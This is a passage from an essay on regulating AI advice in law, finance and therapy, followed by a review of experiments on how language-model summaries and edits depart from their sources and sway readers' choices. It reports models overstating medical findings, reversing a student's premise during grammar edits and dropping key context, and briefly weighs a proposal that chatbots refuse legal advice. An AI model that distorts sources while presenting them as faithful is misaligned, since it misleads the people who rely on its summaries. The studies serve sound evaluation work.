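The case for relaxing the rules starts with people who have no lawyer. In *A profession at the crossroads*, Riehl (2024) estimates that 80% of consumers' legal needs go unmet. People without lawyers filed half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025, according to Pierga. For many of them, the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine. Riehl, who works for a legal research company, adds that if chatbots were banned from giving advice, the best tools would be left to people who can already afford lawyers, since lawyers may use the same models. Self-represented litigants are already using these tools, and Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of their filings.

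Riehl also argues that other laws protect consumers better. Someone who receives bad advice can sue for negligence, misrepresentation or breach of contract, while arguably only a prosecutor or attorney general can bring a licensing case. This is convincing for large losses, but a tenant who loses a $2,000 deposit because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline is unlikely to hire a lawyer to sue an AI company. An attorney general can act for thousands of such people at once, which is a reason to keep some public enforcement even if the ban on advice is lifted.

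The risk of bad advice is greatest for people who cannot recognise it. Pierga quotes the Georgetown law professor Jonah Perlin, who thinks AI gives people access to the legal system they would not otherwise have, but warns that it can look convincing when it is wrong. A Missouri appeals court ordered a self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 over an appeal that included invented cases, and another litigant in Michigan had to pay $2,900. The Seventh Circuit declined to impose a penalty in a similar case in January 2026. In each case the user was responsible for the filing, even if software had invented the citations. OpenAI is therefore right that judges can deal with bad filings, but relying on judges leaves users and their opponents to bear the consequences of the software's mistakes.

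One proposal is to build software that refuses to give legal advice. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the failure in Dela Torre's case as a design problem, and Pierga quotes its author, Eran Kahana, as saying that OpenAI built no "refusal architecture". A refusal would have prevented the faulty motion, but it would also have prevented the answer Dela Torre most needed, that she had signed away her claims and would probably lose. Telling her not to file applies the law to her facts just as much as telling her to file, so a ban on advice blocks warnings as well as encouragement, unless the software can at least refer the user to a lawyer or a legal aid office.

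Courts have begun to offer a middle course. Pierga describes a chatbot in the Northern District of New York that guides users through procedure, and an assistant that the Alaska court system developed with a technology company. Alaska has also taught clerks and librarians to direct people who use AI to reliable court resources. These services can help with the first two of the five questions, but someone who asks whether to reopen a case still needs advice.

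In England, by contrast, anyone may give legal advice, because Parliament reserved only a few activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised providers. Companies can also seek authorisation for work that relies on AI. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports on one such firm, which the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved in June 2025. Authorisation lets a regulator supervise the company and gives clients someone to complain to, without requiring anyone to decide at each message whether the software has moved from information to advice.

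## General and personal advice in finance and mental health care

Lawyers' licensing rules depend largely on whether someone has applied the law to one person's facts. Financial regulation uses a related idea, personalisation, and regulates general commentary more lightly than a recommendation to a particular customer. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

### A newsletter and its readers

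Christopher Lowe ran an investment advice company. After he was convicted of several offences, including misappropriating a client's money, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked the company's registration in 1981 and barred him from working with other advisers. Lowe kept publishing newsletters. The main one had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers and recommended specific stocks to buy, sell or hold. The SEC asked the courts to stop him.

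Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser is anyone who is paid to advise others about securities, "either directly or through publications or writings". Lowe's newsletters fit that description, but the Act excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" financial publication "of general and regular circulation". Five of the eight justices who took part held that the newsletters qualified for this exclusion. They read "bona fide" as "genuine" and applied it to the newsletter, not to its publisher's past. They also reasoned that Congress had wanted to regulate personal services, since the Act refers repeatedly to "clients" rather than "subscribers", and to avoid licensing the press. Lowe did not become an adviser by recommending particular stocks, because he did not tailor his recommendations to any subscriber's portfolio or needs.

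Justice Byron White and two colleagues thought the majority had misread the Act, because exempting every impersonal publication would leave the words "through publications" with very little to cover. White still sided with Lowe, on constitutional grounds. In his account, people practise a profession when they take a client's affairs "personally in hand" and purport to exercise judgment for the client in light of their circumstances. The government may require a licence for that, but without such a personal connection, a licensing rule restricts speech itself and the First Amendment applies.

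The majority's reading put publishers like Lowe outside the whole Act. White would have let the SEC apply the Act's rules on fraud and reporting to these publishers, and objected only to the ban on publishing. His test is also harder to meet than a simple test of personalisation, because the speaker must purport to act on the customer's behalf as well as know the customer's circumstances.

Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline. The trial court barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and he did not contest the ban on personalised hotline advice. A chatbot resembles the hotline more than the newsletter, since it answers one person at a time.

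### Guidance, targeted support and advice

British law has recently added a category between general and personal advice. A *personal recommendation* is, broadly, a recommendation about a particular investment that a firm presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances. Firms need permission to give one, and help that stops short of a recommendation is usually called *guidance*. The Financial Conduct Authority's policy statement *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) reports that only 9% of adults received regulated advice on investments or pensions in the year to May 2024. Many people cannot afford advice, and firms hold back from giving specific guidance in case it counts as advice.

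The new category is *targeted support*. The FCA made the final rules in February 2026, and they took effect on 6 April. A firm with the right permission defines a segment of customers who share a need and, where relevant, certain characteristics. It then designs a suggestion that suits the segment and offers it to customers who match. The example below is invented.

| | Guidance | Targeted support | Individual advice |
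|---|---|---|---|
| What a saver with £30,000 in cash hears | "Shares can grow faster than cash, but they can also fall" | "This fund may suit people with over £10,000 in cash, no costly debts and no need for the money for five years" | "Put £12,000 in this fund and keep the rest for the house you are buying in 2028" |
| Whom the suggestion has to suit | Nobody in particular | The segment | The saver |

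The FCA accepts that firms can personalise guidance, provided it does not become a recommendation. Targeted support does contain a recommendation, but it uses less personal detail than individual advice. A firm offering targeted support must not define its customer segments in the detail an investment adviser would associate with a comprehensive review of someone's circumstances. It must also tell customers which characteristics it used and that it designed the suggestion for a group.

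A firm cannot make suggestions that depend too much on the individual. It can suggest buying an annuity, which turns savings into a regular income, and can suggest features to look for. But it cannot recommend a particular annuity or suggest merging several pensions into one.

Eight of the organisations that responded to the FCA's consultation saw a tension between these segments and AI, which can tailor a suggestion to each customer. The FCA replied that its rules focus on outcomes and would remain suitable as technology develops. The tension remains because segments can become very small. Ten yes-or-no characteristics can produce 1,024 segments, and 26 can produce about 67 million, more than the number of adults in the United Kingdom, so a firm could describe each customer as a segment of one. The limit on detail is meant to prevent this, but the FCA has not set a number and acknowledges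 that firms will interpret the requirement differently.

### The FCA's position on chatbots

In March 2026 the FCA stated that people who ask a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude for help with financial decisions are not receiving regulated advice. They therefore cannot complain to the Financial Ombudsman or claim from the industry's compensation scheme. A language model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls within the FCA's remit. Whether an answer about a fund counts as regulated advice can therefore depend on what the company set the tool up to do. American medical device law relies on the maker's intention in a similar way.

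This approach lets a company know in advance whether it needs permission, but users may not see the difference. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports on a survey of people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are thinking about it, in which 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated and 32% expected compensation if they lost out by following it. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett argues that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". The objection is persuasive when a chatbot asks about someone's age, debts and plans and then names a fund, because a human who did this for a living would normally need permission.

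The FCA has moved towards warnings and away from new law. In a review for the FCA published in July, its executive director Sheldon Mills did not recommend extending the regulator's remit immediately, but proposed a study of general-purpose models within three to six months, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports that in October an FCA board member acknowledged that the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice was becoming blurred. The regulator urged AI providers to make the limits of their chatbots' guidance clearer. Three days later, its head of consumer investments said it would not advocate legislative change, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

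### AI in therapy in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, draws the line by task. It lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative and supplementary support but not to treat clients.

| Task | Status |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, reminders and billing | Allowed |
| Preparing and maintaining records, including therapy notes | Allowed |
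| Finding and organising outside resources or referrals | Allowed |
| Analysing anonymised data to track progress | Allowed if a professional reviews it |
| Generating recommendations or treatment plans | Only with a professional's review and approval |
| Making independent therapeutic decisions | Forbidden |
| Therapeutic communication with clients, including offering empathy in response to distress | Forbidden |
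| Detecting emotions or mental states | Forbidden |

The therapist remains fully responsible for what the software produces. A therapist who records or transcribes a session and uses AI for supplementary support must first tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

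Summarising session notes is permitted as part of preparing and maintaining records, but sentences in the same summary can belong in different rows of the table. "The client said she sleeps four hours a night" reports what she told the therapist. "The client seems more depressed than last week" may amount to detecting a mental state if the model inferred it from the transcript, although the same words would be harmless if they came from the therapist's notes. "Consider weekly sessions" is a recommendation, so the therapist has to approve it. A summary of a client's progress over ten sessions is harder to place, because the Act mentions tracking progress only with anonymised data, and a client's notes are not anonymous.

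These distinctions sensibly depend on who made the judgment, but a therapist who sees only the finished summary may be unable to tell who made it. It would help if the tool linked every statement about the client's mood to the therapist's own words, though the links wouldn't show what the summary left out.

The Act also forbids companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. It exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and do not purport to offer therapy. This resembles the exemption for newsletters in *Lowe*. A published breathing exercise for panic attacks is clearly exempt. An app that asks about someone's attacks, chooses an exercise and adjusts it each week is closer to treatment, even if every exercise also appears in a book.

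### Free speech and the requirement of a licence

A licensing rule may conflict with the First Amendment if the advice it covers consists entirely of words. American courts apply *strict scrutiny* to many laws that single out speech for its content. Under this test, which few laws pass, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. For content-neutral laws, courts apply *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires a weaker justification.

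Upsolve, a non-profit, wants to train people who are not lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers facing debt-collection lawsuits. One of them is John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx. They would help each person fill in a simple form, but New York treats this help as practising law without a licence. In 2022 a judge applied strict scrutiny and sided with Upsolve. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set the judge's order aside in September 2025. Keckley (2025), in *2nd Circ. Allows NY AG To Curb Nonprofit's Debtor Coaching*, reports that the appeals court agreed that the rules regulate speech but considered them content-neutral.

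Another trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, then dismissed the case in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group's Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Kaplan found the rules narrowly tailored to the state's interest in protecting people from incompetent or unethical representation. The Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's challenge to the 2025 decision, and by June the case was back at the Second Circuit, where it still appears to be pending. According to Shapiro's *Amicus Brief*, a central question is whether the state needs evidence that Upsolve's advice harms anyone.

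Berry and Greenberg (2026), in *Upsolve v. James*, object that New York turns a conversation into a crime "based solely on its content". They have a point, because nobody can tell whether Udo-Okon gave legal advice without knowing what he said. The usual reply is that a licence regulates conduct. White made this argument in *Lowe*, comparing a professional's words to the offer and acceptance that create a contract. The comparison fits a broker who manages a client's money better than it fits a volunteer who only talks.

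The Supreme Court rejected a version of this reply on 31 March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who used only conversation, challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning treatment intended to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that the lower courts had upheld the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. The justices ruled for Chiles by eight votes to one. According to SCOTUSblog, they found that the law discriminated against her because of the views she expressed, and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny. The ruling did not strike down the ban, but the Court strongly hinted that the ban would fail that test.

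Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* defends the older view that health professionals' words are incidental to the care they provide, and warns that the ruling weakens states' power to protect children. This concern is serious because a therapist's words can injure a patient much as a badly chosen drug can.

*Chiles* does not decide Upsolve's case. Chiles already had a licence, and Colorado restricted which view she could express to her clients. New York requires a licence whether the volunteer tells a debtor to fight the lawsuit or to pay, so its rule does not favour a view. But Kaplan ruled before the Supreme Court decided *Chiles*, and Upsolve can now argue that the decision makes it harder to describe pure conversation as conduct. A company that challenged the Illinois therapy law could make the same argument. Illinois could answer that it forbids therapeutic conversation by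 AI regardless of viewpoint. The company would also have to persuade a court that a model's replies are protected speech.

### Can a chatbot that remembers its user be impersonal?

A chatbot with a memory stores facts from earlier conversations and adds some of them to the model's input when the user asks something new. Having a memory does not make every reply personal. If a user asks when the tax year ends, the answer should be the same whatever the chatbot knows about them. One way to state the condition is that the history must not change the probability of any reply:

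*P*(reply | question, history) = *P*(reply | question)

A company can test whether a chatbot's memory of a user changes its answers by running the same question many times with the memory on and off. Requiring identical answers would be too strict, since a chatbot that remembers that someone prefers French is not giving personal financial advice. The comparison should cover only what could affect the user's decision, such as which options appear, in what order and with what warnings.

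Suppose two people ask, "What do people usually do with £20,000 in savings?" The software has stored from earlier chats that one is 27 and has no debts, and that the other is 61 and retires next year. It tells the younger user that many people choose a global share fund, and the older user that many people choose savings accounts and short-term government bonds. Neither reply mentions the user, and a newspaper could print both, but all its readers would see both replies, whereas the software shows each user only one.

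The reply fails the equality test and should count as personal. A test based only on wording would let a company avoid the rules by deleting the word "you". The majority in *Lowe* anticipated something similar when it distinguished real newsletters from personal communications "masquerading in the clothing of newspapers". It also noted that the SEC had not shown any individualised, investment-related interactions between Lowe and his subscribers, whereas a chatbot has them whenever it discusses someone's savings.

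White's test gives a less certain answer. The chatbot's operator has the user's circumstances on file, but a reply about what "many people" do does not openly purport to exercise judgment for anyone. A company could therefore argue that hiding the personalisation keeps it outside professional practice, which would reward the less honest design. The British definition avoids this problem because a recommendation based on a customer's circumstances can be personal even if the firm never presents it as suitable for them. The recommendation must still concern a particular investment, so "government bonds" might not be specific enough. On the FCA's current view, advice from a general-purpose chatbot would be unregulated anyway.

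Targeted support is a better model for such replies. If the operator had to disclose which characteristics it used, the older user would learn that the answer was meant for people close to retirement, and could correct that assumption if their retirement date had changed.

The strongest objection to using personalisation as a legal test is that it can reward a company for ignoring what it knows. Suppose the older user once mentioned large credit card debts. If the chatbot ignored them, its answer would stay impersonal, but the user would miss the suggestion to repay them first. The FCA does not allow this in targeted support, where a firm must withhold a suggestion if it knows, or ought to know, something about the customer that indicates the suggestion may be unsuitable. The firm does not have to search everything it holds, so it might still miss a debt that the customer mentioned in a chat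 two years ago.

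## What experiments show about summaries

Some legal disputes over AI summaries depend on facts that researchers can measure. Google told the Munich court that sensible users do not trust AI blindly, and the FDA exempts some decision support software because doctors can review the basis of its recommendations. Researchers can measure how often summaries depart from their sources by comparing the texts, but they have to study readers to find out whether the summaries change people's decisions.

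### Four ways to depart from a source

A summary can state something its source does not support (invention) or leave out something that matters (omission). It can make the source seem more positive, more negative or more focused on one topic than it is (changed emphasis). It can keep a claim but make it broader or more certain (changed strength).

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had a model correct the grammar of a student's essay on self-driving cars, and the model reversed one of the student's premises. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared medical abstracts with models' summaries of them. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, compared product reviews with models'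 summaries of them.

| Departure | Source | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
| Omission | A drug improved young diabetics' blood sugar over 26 weeks, "without an effect on BMI" | The drug is "an effective and safe treatment option", with no mention of 26 weeks or BMI |
| Changed emphasis | A tablet has serious faults, but "I still really enjoy it most of the time" | A few words of praise, then a list of faults |
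| Changed strength | Each healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of diabetes | Every healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" |

The categories overlap. Leaving out the 26-week limit, for example, is an omission that also broadens the claim about the drug. A shift of emphasis can be as hard to detect as an omission, because every sentence in the summary may be true.

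### How often models change a source

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the product review study, measured emphasis through sentiment. A language model labelled each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. Averaged over all the models tested, the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases. In 10.12% of cases the summary drew disproportionately on the beginning of the text. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* lists six models, from three small open ones to Gemma-3-27B and GPT-3.5-turbo. None was a leading model when the study appeared in December 2025.

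The earlier version breaks down the results for four models that summarized 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Three of the models changed a review's label (positive, neutral or negative) in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and the small model Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5%. The most common change was from a positive review to a neutral summary. Only 1.6% to 4% of review summaries, depending on the model, switched from positive to negative or the reverse.

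A changed label is not always a mistake. The tablet's reviewer begins with praise, complains about storage and battery life, and ends by returning the tablet. The labelling model rated the review neutral and GPT-3.5-turbo's summary negative. A shopper might reasonably consider the return the most important fact in the review, in which case a negative summary is appropriate. The 26.42% therefore includes defensible judgments about importance as well as errors, and without human-written summaries for comparison, it is hard to say how many changes are unavoidable.

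Peters and Chin-Yee measured how strong the claims were in 4,900 summaries, written by ten models, of abstracts and articles from leading scientific and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it applied a finding to a whole category without saying how many members it covers, used the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had such a conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with LLaMA 3.3 70B.

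Some of these changes are harmless. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would act differently because of the change in tense. But a doctor might well act on the claim that a drug is safe for young diabetics when the trial lasted only 26 weeks.

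Four older models, given a simple request, wrote 800 summaries of abstracts. They turned a description into a recommendation 19 times and a recommendation into a description 30 times. On this evidence, those models often overstated findings but did not tend to turn them into advice. The distinction matters for rules that treat recommendations more strictly than information, because a summary can overstate a drug's safety without recommending the drug.

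The largest set of figures on invention and omission comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers and missing context in 14%.

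Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and a true answer can have a useless link, so the 45% is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini accounts for much of that 31%, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The assistants also had to find their sources before summarising them, so bad summaries cannot be told apart from bad searches in the audit's results. The journalists were also judging products that compete with their employers for audiences.

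The questions that caused the most trouble required judgment or concerned fast-moving events. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a similar weakness in chatbots, which can get the facts right but fail on context and judgment.

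In medical summaries, omissions may be more common than invented details, as they were in the physicians' comments that Kahl and colleagues collected. But such counts do not measure harm. Leaving out an assessment for a kidney transplant counts the same as leaving out an old blood test, although only the missing assessment is likely to affect an operation.

### Edits that change the conclusion

A model can also change a text's meaning without being told to shorten it. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays that university students had written about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert had commented on each draft, and the students had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku, and asked for edits ranging from a general revision to grammar corrections only.

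Researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far each revision had moved from the draft. The students' revisions shifted the meaning slightly, in various directions. The models' revisions shifted it further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

One student conceded that both sides "make valid points" before concluding that the benefits of self-driving cars outweighed the drawbacks. In its general revision, gpt-5-mini removed that concession and described continued deployment as "the responsible course". Another student thought that America was "perhaps" not ready, because the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages. Claude-haiku was supposed to correct only the grammar, but it deleted "perhaps" and reversed the reason, leaving the illogical claim that America is not ready because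 the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

The distances reflect a text's wording as well as its meaning, so they should be read cautiously. The models also received the experts' comments, some of which concerned claims and evidence, so even the grammar test was harder than ordinary copy-editing. The experiment does not show how often a model reverses a conclusion, but it weakens the argument that a tool acts as a conduit because its user asked it not to change the substance. A maker who relies on that argument would need to check the output against the source.

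### Comparisons with people and newer models

People exaggerate too, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had already written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions, but the odds for the models' summaries were 4.85 times as high as for the experts'. The corresponding ratio of probabilities is smaller. If 20% of the experts' summaries had generalised conclusions, for example, about 55% of the models' would, not 97%.

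The comparison sets a high standard, since these experts write for other experts. A university press office has more reason to exaggerate, so a model might do better against its press releases. But at the hospital, the alternative to a model is a doctor who reads or summarises the file, so comparing the model with medical experts is more useful than comparing it with publicists.

Readers may prefer an abstract that a model has edited to one written by people. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 readers with training in machine learning or related subjects three versions of research abstracts. Each paper's own authors had written one version, Llama 3.1 8B had edited another, and the same model had written the third from the full paper. Readers rated the edited version highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the version written entirely by the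 model lowest. They could not reliably tell the versions apart, although they were confident that they could. They also gave higher ratings to abstracts they believed a person had written.

These ratings measure how trustworthy an abstract seems, not how well it matches the paper. Together with the essay experiment, they suggest that editing by a model might change what a writer meant while making readers trust the text more. Nobody has shown both effects in the same texts, and the two teams used different models.

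Whether newer models summarise more faithfully depends on the measure. Between the BBC's own audit and the later joint one, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite trend for generalised conclusions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced them for 34 of the 100 medical abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo for 50 and ChatGPT-4o for 65. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that training on human ratings may reward confident, widely applicable statements. However, ChatGPT-4.5 produced generalised conclusions for 41 abstracts, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts.

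The newest models named in these studies date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The EBU wanted to continue its audit on a rolling basis, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page by DW, one of the participating broadcasters. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, and it does not appear to have published a repeat by early December.

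### What changes readers' choices

The sentiment study also tested whether changed emphasis affects decisions. The researchers had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or models' summaries of those reviews. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The paper describes this as "32% more likely", but it is a difference of 32 percentage points, or an increase of about 62%.

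This is good evidence that a badly distorted summary can change a stated choice. It does not show the effect of an average summary, because the researchers deliberately picked examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version's sample, such reversals were rare, and models toned down praise more often than they added it. An average shopper reading randomly selected summaries might therefore be much less affected, or even buy less.

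Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, separated the effect of a summary's content from that of its position on the page. Their 278 participants imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first saw the seller's description. Half then saw an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the others saw the reviews before the summary. After each step, everyone used five-point scales to rate the product and how likely they were to buy it.

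The summaries came from Amazon, and the researchers wrote an opposite version of each by hand. For example, they changed praise for a camera's fast autofocus to a complaint that it was slow, so both versions covered the same features. On average, a summary moved people's intention to buy by about 0.6 points in the direction of its tone. The table shows how this effect depended on tone and order for a participant with an average earlier rating, calculated from the coefficients Wang and colleagues report.

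| | Summary shown before the reviews | Summary shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive summary | 0.30 points up | 0.21 points up |
| Negative summary | 1.35 points down | 0.56 points down |

A negative summary had more than twice the effect when it came first. The gap between positive and negative summaries may be partly due to sellers describing their products favourably, which leaves ratings more room to fall than to rise. Still, the difference between the columns is large and comes only from the page layout. Search engines that place an AI answer above the links use the position where Wang and colleagues found the stronger influence.

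When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants moved about twice as far towards the reviews as towards the summary. They also rated the reviews as more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. This partly supports Google's claim that users do not trust AI blindly, since people who went on to read the reviews often changed their minds. But everyone in the experiment had to look at both, whereas some users read only the overview.

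The experiment did not include a summary written by a person, so it cannot show that AI summaries are more persuasive than human ones. It also measured intentions to buy, not purchases. Zhai and Ching (2026) provide evidence on sales from Amazon, where they studied how fake reviews affect AI summaries. They argue that fake reviews carry too much weight in the summaries because the software picks out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than genuine ones do.

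Another version of their paper, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, reports that sellers who manipulated reviews received more positive summaries than other sellers with similar average ratings. The manipulators' sales ranks also improved more than their competitors' after AI summaries arrived. Zhai and Ching had to infer which products were likely to have fake reviews, and other changes at the same time may have helped the manipulators. But if their explanation is right, a summary that invents nothing can still mislead buyers by treating the most frequent themes as the most important.

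Models can also influence the opinions people express. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use gpt-4o-mini. Among those who relied on it heavily, essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the model. People without a firm opinion may have left more of the writing to it, so the trial does not prove that the model made them neutral.

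The same team examined peer reviews for a large AI conference in 2026. A language model had written or heavily edited about 21% of them, and the scores in those reviews averaged one point higher than the scores in reviews by people. Scores help determine which papers a conference accepts, so reviewing is closer to a consequential decision than a shopping survey is. But reviewers who leave the work to a model might have given higher scores anyway.

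### Which remedies help

**Source links** are the most common remedy, but they help only if readers open them. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In a survey cited by the EBU and BBC, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, and people with that much trust have little reason to check a summary.

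The link also has to lead to the right page. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed its answer to a Radio France programme but linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. It also did not mention that the programme was satire. Other assistants had far fewer sourcing problems than Gemini, so companies can evidently reduce such errors, although even a correct link does little about omissions.

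**Extracts** would prevent a model from strengthening a claim, because readers would see the author's own words. Ordinary software should do the copying. In the answer about Musk, Gemini also misquoted the programme, changing the tense of a sentence and adding "no, no". A program that accepts only exact matches with the source would have rejected the quotation.

Accurate extracts can still give a false impression. Someone could quote the tablet review as saying "I still really enjoy it most of the time" or "I am returning the tablet", and either quotation would be genuine. In the shopping experiment, this kind of selection influenced participants at least as much as the AI summaries did. Participants read real reviews in the customers' own words, but the researchers had chosen either four favourable ones or four critical ones. Extracts make it clearer who said what, but they don't ensure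 that the selection is neutral.

Telling models to be careful has had disappointing results. Peters and Chin-Yee told some models not to introduce any inaccuracies when summarising 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the abstracts had a generalised conclusion, and the table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
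| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Only Claude improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they acknowledge that this explanation is untested. Lowering the models' temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words, worked better. Reducing it from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Most chatbot users cannot change this setting, but a hospital's software supplier usually can. The researchers also suggest that developers have their systems request summaries in the past tense, which would at least stop the summaries from presenting a trial's result as a timeless fact.

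Telling a model not to omit anything did not work much better. When Alessa and colleagues instructed Llama-3-8B not to omit any portion of the text or alter its sentiment, the share of summaries with changed sentiment rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for product reviews and fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for news interviews. The review summaries resembled their sources more closely overall, but the share that concentrated on the beginning rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. None of the 18 remedies the team tried worked for every model and every problem. The most effective remedy for changed sentiment in reviews made negative words less likely, and it cut the rate by only 0.9 percentage points. Using that remedy to summarise a patient's file would be dangerous, because a negative word such as "severe" may be the most important one in the file.

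These instructions were also very general, and left the model to decide what matters. A hospital could instead require every summary before an operation to follow the anaesthetists' checklist. Neither team tested such a list, but it would make omissions easier to detect. If the software must write something under each heading, even "none found", someone can check that entry by searching the file. The list would not help with a fact that has no heading, and an assessment for a kidney transplant could easily be one.

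Showing the source material before a summary reduces the summary's influence but doesn't make it more accurate. In the shopping experiment, putting the reviews first cut the effect of a negative summary by more than half. A shop can easily put four reviews above a summary, but a surgeon who has to read 40 pages first no longer needs the summary. The software could instead show the cardiologist's own sentence about the valve before summarizing the rest.

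## What experiments show about retrieval and ranking

A summary that matches its sources can still mislead readers if the software picked the wrong ones. AI search tools usually use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software retrieves passages and a language model writes an answer from them.

### How ten passages become three

Suppose someone asks, "Did the roofer keep a customer's deposit?" and the tool has ten passages to search. An *embedding model* turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called *vectors*. The software then compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *p*, often by their cosine similarity:

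cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

To get *q* · *p*, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The length |*q*| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in *q*. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. If the question's vector is (1, 2, 2) and the customer's review is (2, 3, 6), the score is 20 / (3 × 7) = 0.95. The customer later withdrew the complaint on another page: "The roof is finished and I take back what I wrote." If that page's vector is (6, 2, 3), it scores 16 / (3 × 7) = 0.76. The page is directly relevant to the question, but it never mentions a deposit.

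| Rank | Passage | Score | Did the roofer keep the deposit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's review | 0.95 | Yes |
| 2 | A copy of the review on another site | 0.94 | Yes |
| 3 | A forum post quoting the review | 0.91 | Yes |
| 4 | A blog post retelling the review | 0.88 | Yes |
| 5 | A second forum post quoting the review | 0.85 | Yes |
| 6 | The customer's withdrawal | 0.76 | No |
| 7 | General advice on paying deposits | 0.71 | Not mentioned |
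| 8 | The roofer's price list | 0.62 | Not mentioned |
| 9 | A bankruptcy court record | 0.55 | Not mentioned |
| 10 | The roofer's opening hours | 0.40 | Not mentioned |

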